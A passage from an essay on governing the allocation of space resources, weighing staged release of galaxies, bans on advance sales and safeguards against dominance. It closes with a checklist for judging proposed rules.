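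For example, suppose two sides hold 60 and 40 units, and each side's percentage growth rate is proportional to what it holds. When the larger side has quadrupled to 240, the smaller has only doubled to 80, so the larger side's share has risen from 60 to 75 percent.

This danger comes almost entirely from nearby resources. Title to a galaxy that no probe can reach for millions of years won't help anyone win a conflict this century, but a solar collector near the Sun might. The first stage could therefore cover distant galaxies, with the solar system under joint control. Forethought suggests that limits on claiming space resources could take effect automatically, for example once the space economy reached 1 percent of the size of Earth's.

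The critic of *AI 2040* who wants to ban sales would do the reverse and start with everything within 1,000 light-years. That region has very roughly 10 million stars, or one for every 800 people. This would be plenty to live on, since even a star a hundredth as bright as the Sun would give each of its 800 owners over 200 million times as much power as all of humanity uses today. Nearly the whole endowment would stay open to correction, but the first stage would include the resources that could make one group dominant.

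The critic's later stages would also be extremely slow if everyone who had settled by then had a say in each one. When settlement reaches a distance of d light-years, sending a question from Earth to the edge and getting answers back takes 2d years. If each stage added 1,000 light-years to the radius, reaching Andromeda would take about 2,500 stages, and the messages alone would take more than 6 billion years. If each stage instead doubled the radius, 12 stages after the first 1,000 light-years would be enough, and the messages would take about 8 million years. Settlers at the edge would be closest to the next shell, so someone would have to stop them from taking it early. The guard that Forethought proposes for every probe could do this by blocking departures to regions nobody has released.

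Sales could defeat either schedule. If people could sell their claims to later stages in advance, a buyer could own most of the endowment before anyone had learned anything from the first stage. A staged rule should therefore at least ban sales of galaxies that it hasn't yet released.

There is some historical reason to hope that early holders will give up an advantage. The interim agreements behind Intelsat, the satellite network, gave the American partner about 61 percent of the ownership and votes. The permanent agreements that replaced them nine years later limited any one member to 40 percent of the votes. The UN Charter provided for a possible review after ten years, but the review conference has never taken place, and the five permanent members of the Security Council still have their vetoes.

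The UN Charter's terms stay in force unless all five permanent members accept a change, whereas Intelsat's founders had called their first terms temporary. Releasing galaxies in stages would be safest if unreleased galaxies went to persons equally by default and early holders needed broad consent to change that. The default would have to use a new count of people at each stage, with safeguards against copying people to gain shares. Otherwise, it would repeat any mistake in the first register.

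On balance, stages are worth using for distant galaxies, where delay does little harm and early owners gain little power. They are riskier inside the solar system, where the first stage could determine who controls all the later ones.

### A checklist for judging a proposed rule

| What to check | Sign that the rule is failing |
| --- | --- |
| Does it say who holds title, who benefits and who decides? | It guarantees people a benefit, but a government sets the amount each year. |
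| Does each person count equally? | Moving a border or changing citizenship changes how much someone's share is worth. |
| Can people leave with a usable share? | Those who stay decide what a leaver gets, or the leaver has no ship and nowhere to go. |
| Do outvoted people control anything? | A view with 18 percent support gets no galaxies. |
| Can anyone gain by regrouping or copying? | New states, communities or digital minds appear just before the count. |
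| Would the strongest party still comply after pulling ahead? | The only safeguard is a promise that nobody else could enforce. |
| What happens to people who don't choose? | The default manager ends up with more galaxies than any community people chose. |
| Can people correct a mistake? | Those who gained most from the first stage can veto any change to the next. |
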